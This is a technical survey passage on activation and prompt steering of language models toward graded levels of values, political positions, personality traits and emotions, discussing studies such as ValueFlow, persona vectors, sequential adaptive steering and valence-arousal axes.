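| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5.7 |

The average rises at every step, but only prompt A shows graded control. The replies to prompt B jump from one extreme to the other, and those to prompt C move the wrong way.

The symmetry between upward and downward shifts also depends on the model's starting score. A model that already scores 6 out of 7 on security has little room to rise, so a small upward shift does not mean that steering failed.

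### An intensity scale built from rankings

Researchers usually measure strength by asking a language model to rate it. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) found these ratings unstable. They had several models rate texts from −10 (strongly opposes a value) to +10 (strongly supports it). The highest and lowest ratings of the same text were 7.1 points apart on average, and 48% of the time the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Scores based on rankings reduced these figures to 2.8 points and 29%.

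The ValueFlow scale therefore starts from comparisons. For each of 32 values, the researchers collected up to 10,000 texts and had five models judge which of two texts supported the value more strongly, with 30 comparisons centred on each text. They then looked for the scores θ that best explained the results, assuming that text A beats text B with probability

P(A beats B) = e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B))

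Under this formula, a text one unit above another wins 73% of the time. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −10 to +10. If at least two of seven models labeled a score implausible, they averaged it with human ratings.

The scored texts are anchors for scoring new replies. A judge model, Gemma-3-27B, receives a reply and five anchors spread across the scale, and ranks all six from most supportive to most opposing. It does this three times with different anchors. The anchors' scores stay fixed, and the reply gets the score that makes the three rankings most likely. If the anchors are at −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 and the reply ranks between 0 and 4, its most likely score is about 2.

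The scale agrees reasonably well with human judgments. The anchor scores differed from people's ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for four models that rated the texts directly. When people sorted texts into six bands of intensity, they chose the same band as the ranking method 61% of the time, and the same or a neighbouring band 87%. The scale is probably precise enough to separate slight support from strong support, but not a score of 5 from a score of 6.

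### Asking ten models for four strengths

For its main results, ValueFlow used prompts to tell models how strongly to hold a value and did not change their activations. These results show how well models can express degrees of a value on request, but they do not show whether a steering vector can produce those degrees.

The 32 values consist of 12 from Schwartz's theory, six moral foundations, seven duties and seven kinds of rights. Each value had four target levels: −2 (strongly rejects), −1 (slightly rejects), +1 (slightly values) and +2 (strongly values). One type of prompt stated the level in words, as in "You are a person that weakly values" followed by a definition. The other gave the model texts from the matching part of the scale, presented as ones a user had written or agreed with, and an instruction to infer the user's values. Ten models answered 500 questions about opinions and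 moral choices, and the researchers measured how far each score moved from the model's default answer.

| Models | Response to the target levels |
|---|---|
| Phi-4, Claude 4 Sonnet | Very weak, with almost no fall in values such as benevolence even at −2 |
| Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b | Weak, and mostly upward |
| GPT-4.1, Mistral Small 3.1 | Moderate in both directions |
| Grok-4, Gemma-3-27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4-32B | Strong, including large falls in universalism and benevolence |

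The results also differed by value. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism and most of the rights could be raised but were hard to lower, while many of Schwartz's values and the duties moved both ways. Security mostly moved down, probably because the models already endorsed it strongly.

Having little room to rise can explain why security did not increase, but not why benevolence did not fall in some models, since a model that starts out benevolent has plenty of room to become less so. The replies to one question suggest other reasons. The researchers asked the models to strongly reject the well-being of people close to them, and then to choose between donating to charity and buying a luxury they had been saving for. Gemini chose the luxury. Claude declined to play the role, Phi-4 proposed splitting the money, and Qwen3 described its rejection of other people's happiness but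 donated anyway.

Refusals were most common at −2, and Claude refused far more often than other models on universalism and benevolence. Phi-4 rarely refused on these values but was just as hard to steer downwards. So refusal only partly explains this difficulty, and safety training may also make models soften a role without openly refusing it.

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues define steerability as producing a reply whose measured intensity is close to the target. But in their main results they report the distance from the default answer, which shows that a prompt shifted a value but not whether it reached the requested level. If the target is 5 and two models start at 0 and 4, a gain of 5 puts the first on target and the second at 9, near the top of the scale. The prompts based on users' texts already have target ranges, such as 3 to 7 for +1, so a better test would count how often replies fall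 within them.

The models' default answers were more one-sided on questions closely related to a value, but steering shifted the answers by a similar amount on related and unrelated questions. When the researchers prompted for strong or strongly negative benevolence only at the start of a 100-turn conversation, the answers of both models they tested drifted back towards neutral. A steering vector could avoid this drift because the experimenter can add it at every token.

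Asking for a whole profile of strengths has some practical benefit. The researchers used 5% of an American opinion survey to estimate value profiles for 22 demographic groups, then gave these profiles to three models and asked them to predict the groups' answers. With profiles based on Schwartz's values, average accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.6% in Qwen3, from 53.2% to 57.8% in Phi-4 and from 57.5% to 58.2% in GLM-4.

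*Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (O'Hagan and Schein, 2023), an earlier experiment, did aim for specific positions, using prompts. It asked models to write the policy positions of a lawmaker at a stated point on the left–right scale, such as +3, and asked another model to place the text on the same scale. The requested and estimated positions matched very closely. Both models received the same list of US senators' positions as a guide, so the match shows that they share a scale, but human readers might place the texts differently. Still, it suggests that models can write recognisably different texts for intermediate positions, so a model may be able to express a position even if steering fails to reach it.

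### Two or five target levels at once

ValueFlow also tested giving models two targets at once. For similar values, the effects roughly added up. When the targets were +2 for one value and +1 for the other, the value with the +2 target moved further, whichever value that was. For opposed values, the models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. When a prompt asked models to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, conformity fell sharply, while hedonism fell less or rose slightly.

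This trade-off is expected under the value circle, where rejecting conformity means moving towards hedonism. But people can rate both values low, and the models were explicitly prompted for that combination. The models therefore seem to follow the usual relationship between the values even when instructed to depart from it.

The researchers assigned five values the levels +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2 in five different arrangements. The value at +2 largely determined the result. Negative targets usually weakened support for a value without turning it into opposition. When universalism was at +2, benevolence ended up near neutral despite a target of −2, and conformity could fall despite a positive target. A middle strength is therefore harder to reach when several values are set together than when one is set alone, because the strongest value also raises or lowers the others.

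### Persona vectors on Qwen3-32B

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues tested activation steering separately, on one model, Qwen3-32B. They followed the persona-vector procedure but replaced the trait descriptions with definitions of Schwartz's values. They applied each vector with coefficients from −10 to +10 and reported the largest effect in each direction. Some values shifted, but the researchers judged the overall control limited. They also trained a small network to turn a value's embedding into an addition to the model's input or internal state, but this method was also weak.

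Reporting the best result from a range of coefficients favours the steering method, so a small maximum is fairly good evidence that these vectors could not move Qwen3-32B far. The maximum doesn't show whether a vector can produce middle levels or keep levels in the right order, since a weak vector could still give smooth control within its range and a strong one could jump between extremes. Qwen3-32B also responded weakly to negative targets in prompts, so some of the difficulty may come from the model.

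The contrast with other steering results may come partly from how the effects were measured. Abootorabi and colleagues found gains with CAA in choices between two fixed answers. A small steering effect can change which answer a model chooses without noticeably changing how strongly it expresses the value in its own words.

### How far the coefficient can go

Large coefficients damage the text, which limits how many levels an experimenter can use. Raj measured this limit for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. He tried coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. He kept the one with the largest effect that lowered accuracy on three tests of knowledge, science and common sense by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, allowing for sampling error. He then repeated the measurements on new questions with the same coefficient.

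Counting each direction separately gives 56 combinations of model and behaviour.

| Permitted loss | Combinations with a nonzero coefficient | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

At the strictest limit, the best permitted coefficient was zero in more than half of the combinations. Some of the coefficients that this limit excluded may have been harmless, because with about 1,500 questions per test, sampling error alone can make a loss of 1 point hard to rule out.

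Steering's effects on behaviour were much more stable than its effects on accuracy. Across all the nonzero settings that Raj selected, steering changed the average probability of the targeted answer by 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect, so the change came from the direction and not merely from disturbing the model. But an average change of 0.12 leaves little room for several distinct levels between no steering and the strongest steering the model can tolerate.

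Even at these settings, steering damaged the model in ways the three tests did not detect. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average. With only 64 problems, though, the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%, and the damage increased steadily with the size of the added vector relative to the model's activations.

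In free text, only sycophancy changed in the right order. On a scale from 0 to 4, its average score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Negative steering lowered sycophancy about twice as much as positive steering raised it. Refusal scored 2.25, 2.62 and 2.51 in the same three conditions, so steering towards refusal slightly reduced it. Raj tested only one coefficient in each direction in free text, so these results cannot show whether halving the coefficient would halve the effect.

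Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to punctuation habits and imitations of famous people, using coefficients from 1 to 20. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. Trait scores typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

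This inverted U means that two different coefficients can give the same trait score. A score of 50 may come from a mildly extraverted reply while scores are still rising with the coefficient, or from a garbled reply once they are falling. An experimenter looking for a middle level therefore has to stay on the rising side and also check coherence, because even there a middling score may reflect confusion rather than moderation.

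Averaged over all trials, steered replies scored 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with around 80 and 88 for prompted replies. These averages seem to include coefficients well past the peak, so they probably overstate how much steering harms replies at a well-chosen strength. Bas and Novak also found that more training examples allowed larger coefficients before quality collapsed, illustrating this with a vegan persona. They used only positive coefficients, so they did not test symmetry.

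The study's evidence for the inverted U is stronger than its evidence about which behaviours are easiest to steer. When Bas and Novak varied the coefficient, style cues and personas such as pirates reached the highest peaks, above personality traits. But in their comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 under steering and personas 67.1.

### The same push on different inputs

Word meanings are a simple example of inputs that need different strengths. Someone who says "some pets sleep in the sun" usually implies that not all of them do, but calling soup "warm" rarely implies that it is not hot. In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho studied 121 word pairs like "some/all" and "warm/hot" in four models. She took the difference between the representations of a sentence with "not all" and one with "all", added it to the representation of the sentence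 with "some", and checked whether the result was closer to the "not all" sentence or the "all" sentence.

Steering every word at the same strength made "not all" readings much more common but erased the differences between words. The rank correlation between words' scores before and after steering was between −0.02 and 0.05. When Cho sorted the words into five grades and steered the higher grades more strongly, the correlation rose to between 0.27 and 0.39.

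In the second result, the experimenter created the differences between words by choosing the strengths, which makes the result less impressive. The first result may also depend on the chosen strength. A push large enough to move nearly every word past the dividing line will hide the differences between the words, but a smaller push might not. Cho measured only the similarity of representations, so neither result shows what the models would write. Still, the experiment illustrates the limits of a constant shift.

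The same vector sometimes moves inputs in opposite directions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of steering varied greatly between inputs, and that irrelevant biases could account for much of this variation. According to Bas and Novak's summary of the study, some behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength, and for some concepts the vector had the opposite of the intended effect.

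This can happen when a vector is biased towards one answer letter. Suppose a vector favours the target answer by 1 unit but, because its training examples were imbalanced, also favours option A by 2 units. The target answer gains 3 units when it is option A and loses 1 when it is option B. If the target is option A in half the questions and option B in the other half, the average gain is 1 unit, even though the vector moved half the questions the wrong way.

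*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun et al., 2025) later confirmed this pattern by testing seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven had the intended effect on average, but results varied widely, and steering often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. No type of prompt was clearly best. Steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, which makes sense because their average represents them well only if they are alike.

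They also found that steering worked better when the positive and negative activations were well separated, whereas the 50-behaviour comparison showed no link between success and the distance between the averages. These findings could both hold if success depends on separation relative to the spread within each group, since two groups with distant averages can still overlap if both are widely scattered.

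Raj's results show that, by 2026, choosing the layer and coefficient carefully gave dependable average effects, but the size of the effect still depended on the subject of the questions. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect went in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, though it was statistically clear in only nine. Among vectors with a clear effect on their original subject, the typical one kept just under half of that effect on the other subject. A coefficient calibrated to produce moderate sycophancy on one subject would therefore produce much less change on the other.

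### Steering along politicians' ideal points

Kim, Evans and Schein started with a continuous measure of politicians' positions instead of contrasting liberal texts with conservative ones. The measure, DW-NOMINATE, estimates American politicians' positions from their votes, and its main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The researchers used the scores of President Trump and everyone who served in the 2019–2021 Congress, 552 people in all. They asked three language models for a statement by each politician and recorded the models' activations just before the statement began.

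They did this separately for each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. Llama 2 7B Chat has 1,024 of them. For each head, they fitted weights θ that predict a politician's score y from the head's activation x, by minimising

Σ (y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

The second term discourages large weights, which would fit noise in the data. The researchers fitted the weights on half the politicians and tested them on the other half. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores.

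| Model | Best single head | Best 32 heads together | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

Shuffling the politicians' scores gave a correlation of about 0.15. Small non-linear networks did no better overall than the linear weights, which supports the idea that the models represent political position along a line.

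A correlation of 0.85 is limited evidence for fine gradation, because separating the two parties in Congress could account for much of it. If the parties were equal in size and did not overlap, weights that separated them perfectly but ordered members randomly within each party would give a correlation of 0.75. By a rough calculation, reaching 0.85 requires a rank correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. The models seem to represent some differences between moderate and extreme members of the same party, but much less clearly than party itself.

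Kim, Evans and Schein also tried to predict the cubes of the scores. Cubing keeps the politicians in the same order but changes the spacing between them. The share of variance explained fell from about 0.8 to 0.6. The drop could mean that equal distances in activation space match equal distances on the political scale. But cubing also enlarges the differences within each party relative to the gap between parties, so weights that mainly detected party would fit worse too.

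The news outlets in the last column are a better test of gradation because they aren't divided into two voting blocs. The researchers asked the models to write reports as 400 outlets would, then predicted each outlet's slant without refitting the weights. The predictions agreed well with ratings by politically balanced panels, so the direction captures more than memorised voting scores.

To steer the models, the researchers scaled the weights by a coefficient α and by how much each head's activations normally vary, then added them to the activations of the most predictive heads. They used seven values of α from −30 to 30 and asked the models for statements on nine issues, including abortion, immigration and free speech. Beyond ±30, the text became incoherent or incomplete. GPT-4o rated the statements on a seven-point scale, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters from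 across the political spectrum.

In all three models, essays became more conservative on average as α rose. With 64 or more heads, the correlation between α and an essay's rating was 0.607 in Llama, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna, so α accounts for about 37% of the variance in Llama's ratings and about 15% in the other two. Differences between issues probably explain some of the rest. Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion and least reliable on subjects such as trust in science, where the researchers suspect the range of positions is narrower.

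This comes closer to a true dose–response curve than most steering studies because it tests seven strengths, uses free text and includes a check against human raters. It establishes that the essays follow the order of the strengths on average, but it is weaker evidence that the middle levels are usable. The 1,134 essays include only one for each combination of model, issue, number of heads and coefficient, so they can't show whether a setting reliably produces a moderate essay. Without steering, all three models also wrote slightly liberal essays on average, so α = 0 does not correspond to the political centre, and the experimenter has to find the centre by testing.

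### What graded labels add to pairs

If activations change linearly with political position, and nothing else differs between the groups, the difference between the average conservative and liberal activations gives the direction. Graded labels are mainly useful because they can separate a trait from group membership.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, political position and party, with party coded as −1 for Democrats and +1 for Republicans. Two Democrats have positions −0.6 and −0.2, and two Republicans have positions 0.2 and 0.6.

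| Method | Resulting direction |
|---|---|
| Republicans' average minus Democrats' average | (0.8, 2) |
| Least-squares fit to party labels | (0, 1) |
| Least-squares fit to positions | (1, 0) |

The difference between averages combines ideology and the badge, but consists mostly of the badge. Fitting the party labels increases the badge's share, because the badge predicts the labels perfectly. Only the fit to positions isolates ideology, because it must also account for differences within each party. Texts with moderate scores on a value such as tradition could similarly separate concern for tradition from the religious vocabulary that strongly traditional texts tend to share.

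Graded labels also let a researcher convert a position along the direction into an estimate on the original scale, and check where the middle of that scale falls instead of assuming it is halfway between the ends. They don't change the intervention, which in this study was still a fixed shift along a straight line.

No direct comparison shows how much graded labels improve steering. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also steered attention heads, but used the difference between the averages of 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts instead of fitted weights. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute a difference in results to the labels.

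Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, compared two directions in the same Llama 3.1 8B activations, both derived from two-way party labels, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one 71.5% of the time along the difference between the party averages, and 94.5% of the time along the direction found by a trained classifier. So a better method of fitting the direction can greatly improve the reading of a trait without graded labels, and some of the accuracy that Kim, Evans and Schein achieved may come from regression alone.

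Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but the classifier also uses only one direction. A simpler explanation is that the difference between averages doesn't account for how much tweets vary for other reasons, such as topic, while the classifier can use a direction that avoids this variation.

Tam's classifier read the activations better, but it did not let her reliably steer the model to the middle. Removing the classifier's direction from the activations sometimes made the text neutral, as in a plain description of Bernie Sanders as a senator from Vermont. But the model then completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that the model may have a general lean, or that later layers restore the signal. Another possible cause is that her two directions differ, so removing the classifier's direction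 leaves a difference between the party averages. By the theorem in *LEACE*, a linear classifier could still use that difference to tell the parties apart.

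## Experiments on steering several traits or emotions together

ValueFlow set as many as five values at once, but only with prompts. Most experiments that combine several steering vectors use the Big Five personality traits instead of values: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). These traits raise the same problem as values because they are correlated in people and their vectors overlap in models.

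### Why added vectors interfere

Steering vectors that are not at right angles change each other's effects. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between its vectors for "concise" and "expert" writing, and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic". If the vectors all have length 1 and an experimenter adds both members of a pair with a coefficient of 1, the activation moves along each vector by 1 plus the cosine. That is 0.55 for the first pair and 1.46 for the second, or about 2.7 times as far. Vectors also differ in length, and the longest one dominates an unweighted sum.

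Adjusting the two coefficients can correct for the overlap within a pair, but steering all of the Big Five requires five such corrections at once. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from texts labelled high or low on each trait. The vectors for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, and those for agreeableness and neuroticism −0.55. The neuroticism vector had a negative cosine with each of the other four. Only the vectors for conscientiousness and extraversion were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.04.

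Vectors interfere in another way when the experimenter adds them at different layers. The first vector changes the activations that reach the later layers, but the second was derived from unsteered activations, so it may no longer point towards its trait. Adjusting the coefficients cannot fix that.

### Forcing vectors to right angles

Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove the overlap before steering, but steering became substantially weaker when they forced all five vectors to be at right angles to each other. They settled on separating only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

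Their measurements suggest why strictly separating the vectors has drawbacks. Three principal components, the directions along which the vectors differ most, accounted for 96% of the variation among the five trait vectors in Llama. For five unrelated vectors, the figure would be at most about 75%. Making five vectors perpendicular to each other requires at least five dimensions, so some of them must rely on directions that barely distinguish the traits.

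In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, three of the same researchers (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) tested whether putting steering directions at right angles prevents side effects. They steered two models up and down on each trait and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers to personality questions from 1 to 5. A trait's shift is its score when steered up minus its score when steered down, so the maximum is 4 points. The table shows the average shift in the five target traits and the average size of the largest side effect that steering each one had on another trait.

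| Model | Vectors | Shift in target trait | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | At right angles | 3.14 | 2.86 |
| Ministral-8B | Original | 2.40 | 2.62 |
| Ministral-8B | At right angles | 2.34 | 2.24 |

Making the steering vectors perpendicular to each other reduced the largest side effects by only 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral. Steering openness in Llama still changed extraversion by 3.0 points, slightly more than it changed openness.

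Control did not weaken this time, probably because the method adjusts all five vectors together and changes each as little as possible. A cruder method, which adjusts the vectors one after another, moved two traits in Llama the wrong way by about 3 points. The researchers attribute this to the order of adjustment. But they report that one adjusted vector's cosine similarity to its original was as low as −1.00, which suggests that the vector was reversed. Standard routines for this adjustment can return either a vector or its reverse, since both are at right angles to the rest, so checking the signs might have fixed much of the problem.

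*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* also reports that fluency for openness fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down. Setting the vectors at right angles may not have caused the drop, however, because the 5.0 and 3.8 come from the earlier study, and fluency fell about as much with vectors that the researchers had only partly separated.

### Why side effects survive at right angles

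*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found the same mismatch in vectors for autonomy, persistence, deference and two other traits. No two had a cosine above 0.086, yet steering one trait still affected others. The paper attributes this to different changes in the activations leading to the same behaviour. Steering vectors can be perpendicular to each other and still overlap with the directions that later layers use to produce other traits. For example, steering openness can change how outgoing the model sounds, even if the openness vector is perpendicular to the one for extraversion.

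The scoring probably also exaggerates the side effects in the Big Five study, because the judge seems to have rated all five traits from answers to questions about only the steered trait. Every shift was a multiple of a tenth when the researchers steered openness, which has ten questions in the questionnaire, and a multiple of an eighth when they steered extraversion, which has eight. The same pattern holds for the other three traits. An answer about enjoying art contains little evidence of conscientiousness, so a judge might fall back on whether the speaker seems generally pleasant.

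The results look like a halo effect. When Llama's vectors are at right angles, 18 of the 20 side effects follow one pattern, in which openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rise together and neuroticism falls. Asking separate questions about each trait would show how much of this pattern comes from the model.

### Training each vector on steered activations

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) introduces sequential adaptive steering to address the interference between layers. The experimenter trains a classifier to separate texts that are high and low on the first trait, and uses its direction as the first steering vector. The experimenter then trains the second classifier on a mix of ordinary activations and activations that the first vector has shifted by random amounts. The third classifier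 trains on activations shifted by both earlier vectors, and so on.

The random shifts train each classifier to ignore the earlier directions. Suppose steering extraversion moves the first of two coordinates, and texts high and low in agreeableness differ in both. Once the first coordinate contains random shifts, it predicts agreeableness poorly, so the classifier relies mainly on the second. The new vector is then nearly at right angles to the old one, and it also works on activations that the old one has already changed.

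Hoppe and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5.

| Vectors | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Trained independently | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

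Training in sequence moved the three traits three to six times as far as independent training did, and it raised perplexity by 46%, compared with 173% for independent training. In a separate comparison across different strengths, training in sequence also achieved higher trait scores at each level of perplexity, so its advantage does not depend on one poor choice of coefficients for independent training.

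The combination is a good test because extraversion and neuroticism are usually negatively correlated, and the result shows that steering can produce a profile that goes against that correlation. But the table covers only one profile, the replies had at most 20 tokens, and the rise in perplexity was close to the 50% limit the researchers had set. They also warn that the safe steering strength for each trait falls as the number of traits grows.

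If an experimenter applied this remedy to values by training a universalism vector after an achievement vector, the training would remove much of the conflict between them. It would then be easier to raise both values, but the experimenter could no longer use the resulting vectors to study how the model relates the two.

### Vector arithmetic in PERSONA

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the overlap and argue that its effects are predictable. They use one persona vector for each end of each trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion, for a total of ten vectors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A judge scores each quality from 0 to 100.

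The main test of independence held the outgoing vector at a coefficient of 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. The side effect on extraversion is small, but the intended effect on agreeableness is also small because the model was already very agreeable and its score had little room to rise.

The "nervous" and "careless" vectors are a harder case because they overlap, with a cosine of 0.60. Raising the nervous coefficient from 0 to 2 increased nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. When Feng and colleagues then added the nervous and inventive vectors together, carelessness rose by 8.4 points, the sum of the 7.7 and 0.7 points by which the two vectors had raised it separately.

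Exact agreement in one example is encouraging, but the example is easy because the nervous and inventive vectors are nearly at right angles and carelessness stayed close to the bottom of its scale, at 11.2. It doesn't show whether effects also add up for two strongly opposed vectors, which is what matters for values such as achievement and benevolence.

The paper describes its vectors as approximately orthogonal, which is hard to reconcile with its measurements. "Calm" and "dependable" have a cosine of 0.75, an angle of 41°. Cosines were also a poor guide to side effects. If the vectors have similar lengths, the nervous vector at a coefficient of 2 moves an activation as far in the careless direction as the careless vector does at 1.2. Yet the nervous vector at 2 raised carelessness only to 18.2, while the careless vector raised it to 83.8 at a coefficient of 1. The side effect was much smaller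 than the cosine implied, whereas in Llama a side effect occurred despite a cosine of zero.

In the PERSONA results, equal increases in the steering coefficient also changed trait scores by very different amounts. Carelessness jumped from 2.8 to 83.8 between coefficients of 0 and 1, while nervousness rose more evenly, from 13.0 to 45.6 to 96.8 at coefficients of 0, 1 and 2. Dependability started at 93.5 and did not rise. Self-interest reached only 20.8, which the researchers attribute to safety training. Setting several traits to "half strength" therefore requires calibrating each one separately.

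### Directions for joint targets

These methods all combine vectors for single traits. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compute a vector for the combination itself and test whether combining the single-trait vectors could have produced it. They use eight styles of perceiving and judging from Carl Jung's theory of personality, which has much weaker scientific support than the Big Five.

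The researchers had language models role-play more than 2,100 fictional characters and complete a questionnaire that scored each character on all eight styles. For a joint target, they added two of the scores, took the ten characters with the highest totals and the ten with the lowest, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. They then found the weights w₁ and w₂ that brought a combination of the two single vectors as close as possible to the joint vector:

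r = u₁₂ − w₁u₁ − w₂u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the single vectors, u₁₂ is the joint vector scaled to length 1, and r is the part of u₁₂ that the single vectors cannot reproduce. The table gives the average length of r for 12 joint targets.

| Single vectors compared with | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own joint vector | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| An unrelated joint vector | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
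| A random vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A remainder of length 0.38 means that the best combination lies only about 22° from the joint vector and accounts for 86% of its squared length, though Zai and colleagues call the remainder substantial. Some of the remainder must be noise, since each vector was computed from ten characters at either end. Computing the same joint vector twice from different characters would show how much of it is noise. The study is more evidence for vector addition as a decent approximation than against it.

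One joint target fits much worse than the rest, with remainders of 0.60 to 0.68 in all three models. It combines introverted sensing, roughly a reliance on familiar experience, with extraverted intuition, the exploration of new possibilities. The tension between these traits resembles the conflict between conservation and openness to change. However, the poor fit is weak evidence that opposed traits cannot be combined by addition, because Jungian theory also opposes three other pairs in the study, and their remainders are mostly ordinary.

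The researchers steered with only one joint vector, which combined logical analysis with exploring possibilities. It changed both scores in Llama. They did not test whether the best combination of single vectors would have steered just as well, so we can't tell from this experiment which approach is better.

Joint vectors also require texts that show the target traits together, and these may be rare. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy. Making the vectors perpendicular gave a clearer picture, but it couldn't make up for the lack of training examples that were warm without being sycophantic, of which there were almost none. To steer toward both achievement and universalism, an experimenter would need texts that sincerely express both values, such as a speech by someone determined to win a prize for work on clean water.

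Prompts can also produce a combination of traits or emotions, and they interact with steering. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors. When the prompt and the vectors agree, they reinforce each other. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) combined personality prompts with average-difference vectors, which worked better than either method alone in 13 of 14 models.

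### When a side effect is an error

Whether a steering vector should affect other traits depends on its purpose. Steering an assistant towards warmth is flawed if it also makes the assistant flatter its users, but when the aim is to simulate people, a vector that raised agreeableness without affecting any other trait would be faulty.

A side effect matches the human pattern only if it has the right size as well as the right sign. If two traits correlate at 0.3 across people, someone one standard deviation above average on the first is, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average on the second. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, the average side effect in Llama with orthogonal vectors was 69% as large as the average effect on the target trait. Correlations between Big Five traits are generally much weaker than 0.69, so even the side effects with the right sign are too large, unless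 the judge inflated them.

The pattern of the side effects is closer to the human pattern. Many psychologists group the Big Five into two broader factors, the Big Two. Stability combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, and plasticity combines extraversion and openness. With neuroticism reversed, the side effects in Llama average 2.6 points between traits in the same group and 1.6 points between traits in different groups. A general halo alone would not produce that difference.

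Blas and colleagues tested a broader set of models and reached a less favourable conclusion. They scaled each vector so that a coefficient of 1 equals the distance from the midpoint between the high and low texts to the average of either group, then increased the coefficient until the generated text stopped being fluent. Each trait responded almost linearly, but the correlations between traits departed from the Big Two, so a method can control the strength of every trait and still get the relations between them wrong.

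One reason may be that models learn which traits go together from how people write about them, and this does not always match how the traits occur together in people. In PERSONA, the vectors for "outgoing" and "careless" had a cosine similarity of 0.64. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a stereotype of extraverts as impulsive, but real extraverts are not noticeably less conscientious than introverts.

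Side effects are easier to judge when steering values, because Schwartz's circle predicts the sign of each one. The experimenter has to write down these predictions before looking at the results, since almost any pattern of side effects resembles some human stereotype.

### From 27 emotions to two axes

Emotions have a structure more like the value circle than personality does. In 1980 the psychologist James Russell arranged emotions in a circle using two dimensions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). Excitement is pleasant and activated, relief is pleasant and calm, and sadness is unpleasant and calm.

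Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for this arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen3 models. Their method turns ordinary contrast vectors into two axes:

1. They started from 211,225 text samples labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, and kept only emotional texts with a single emotion label.
2. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of its texts and subtracted the average for neutral texts. This gave 27 vectors at each layer.
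3. They asked the model to rate each emotion word from −1 to 1 for valence and for arousal, and averaged the ratings over three versions of the question.
4. They subtracted the average of the 27 vectors from each one and found the principal components of what remained.
5. They used the same kind of regression as Kim, Evans and Schein, with a penalty on large weights, to find the mix of components that best predicted the valence ratings, and another for the arousal ratings. They then made the two axes perpendicular.

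Step 2 still uses a two-way contrast, since each text either has the emotion label or is neutral. The degrees come from step 3. This improves on CAA because 27 two-way contrasts together provide positions that no single contrast provides.

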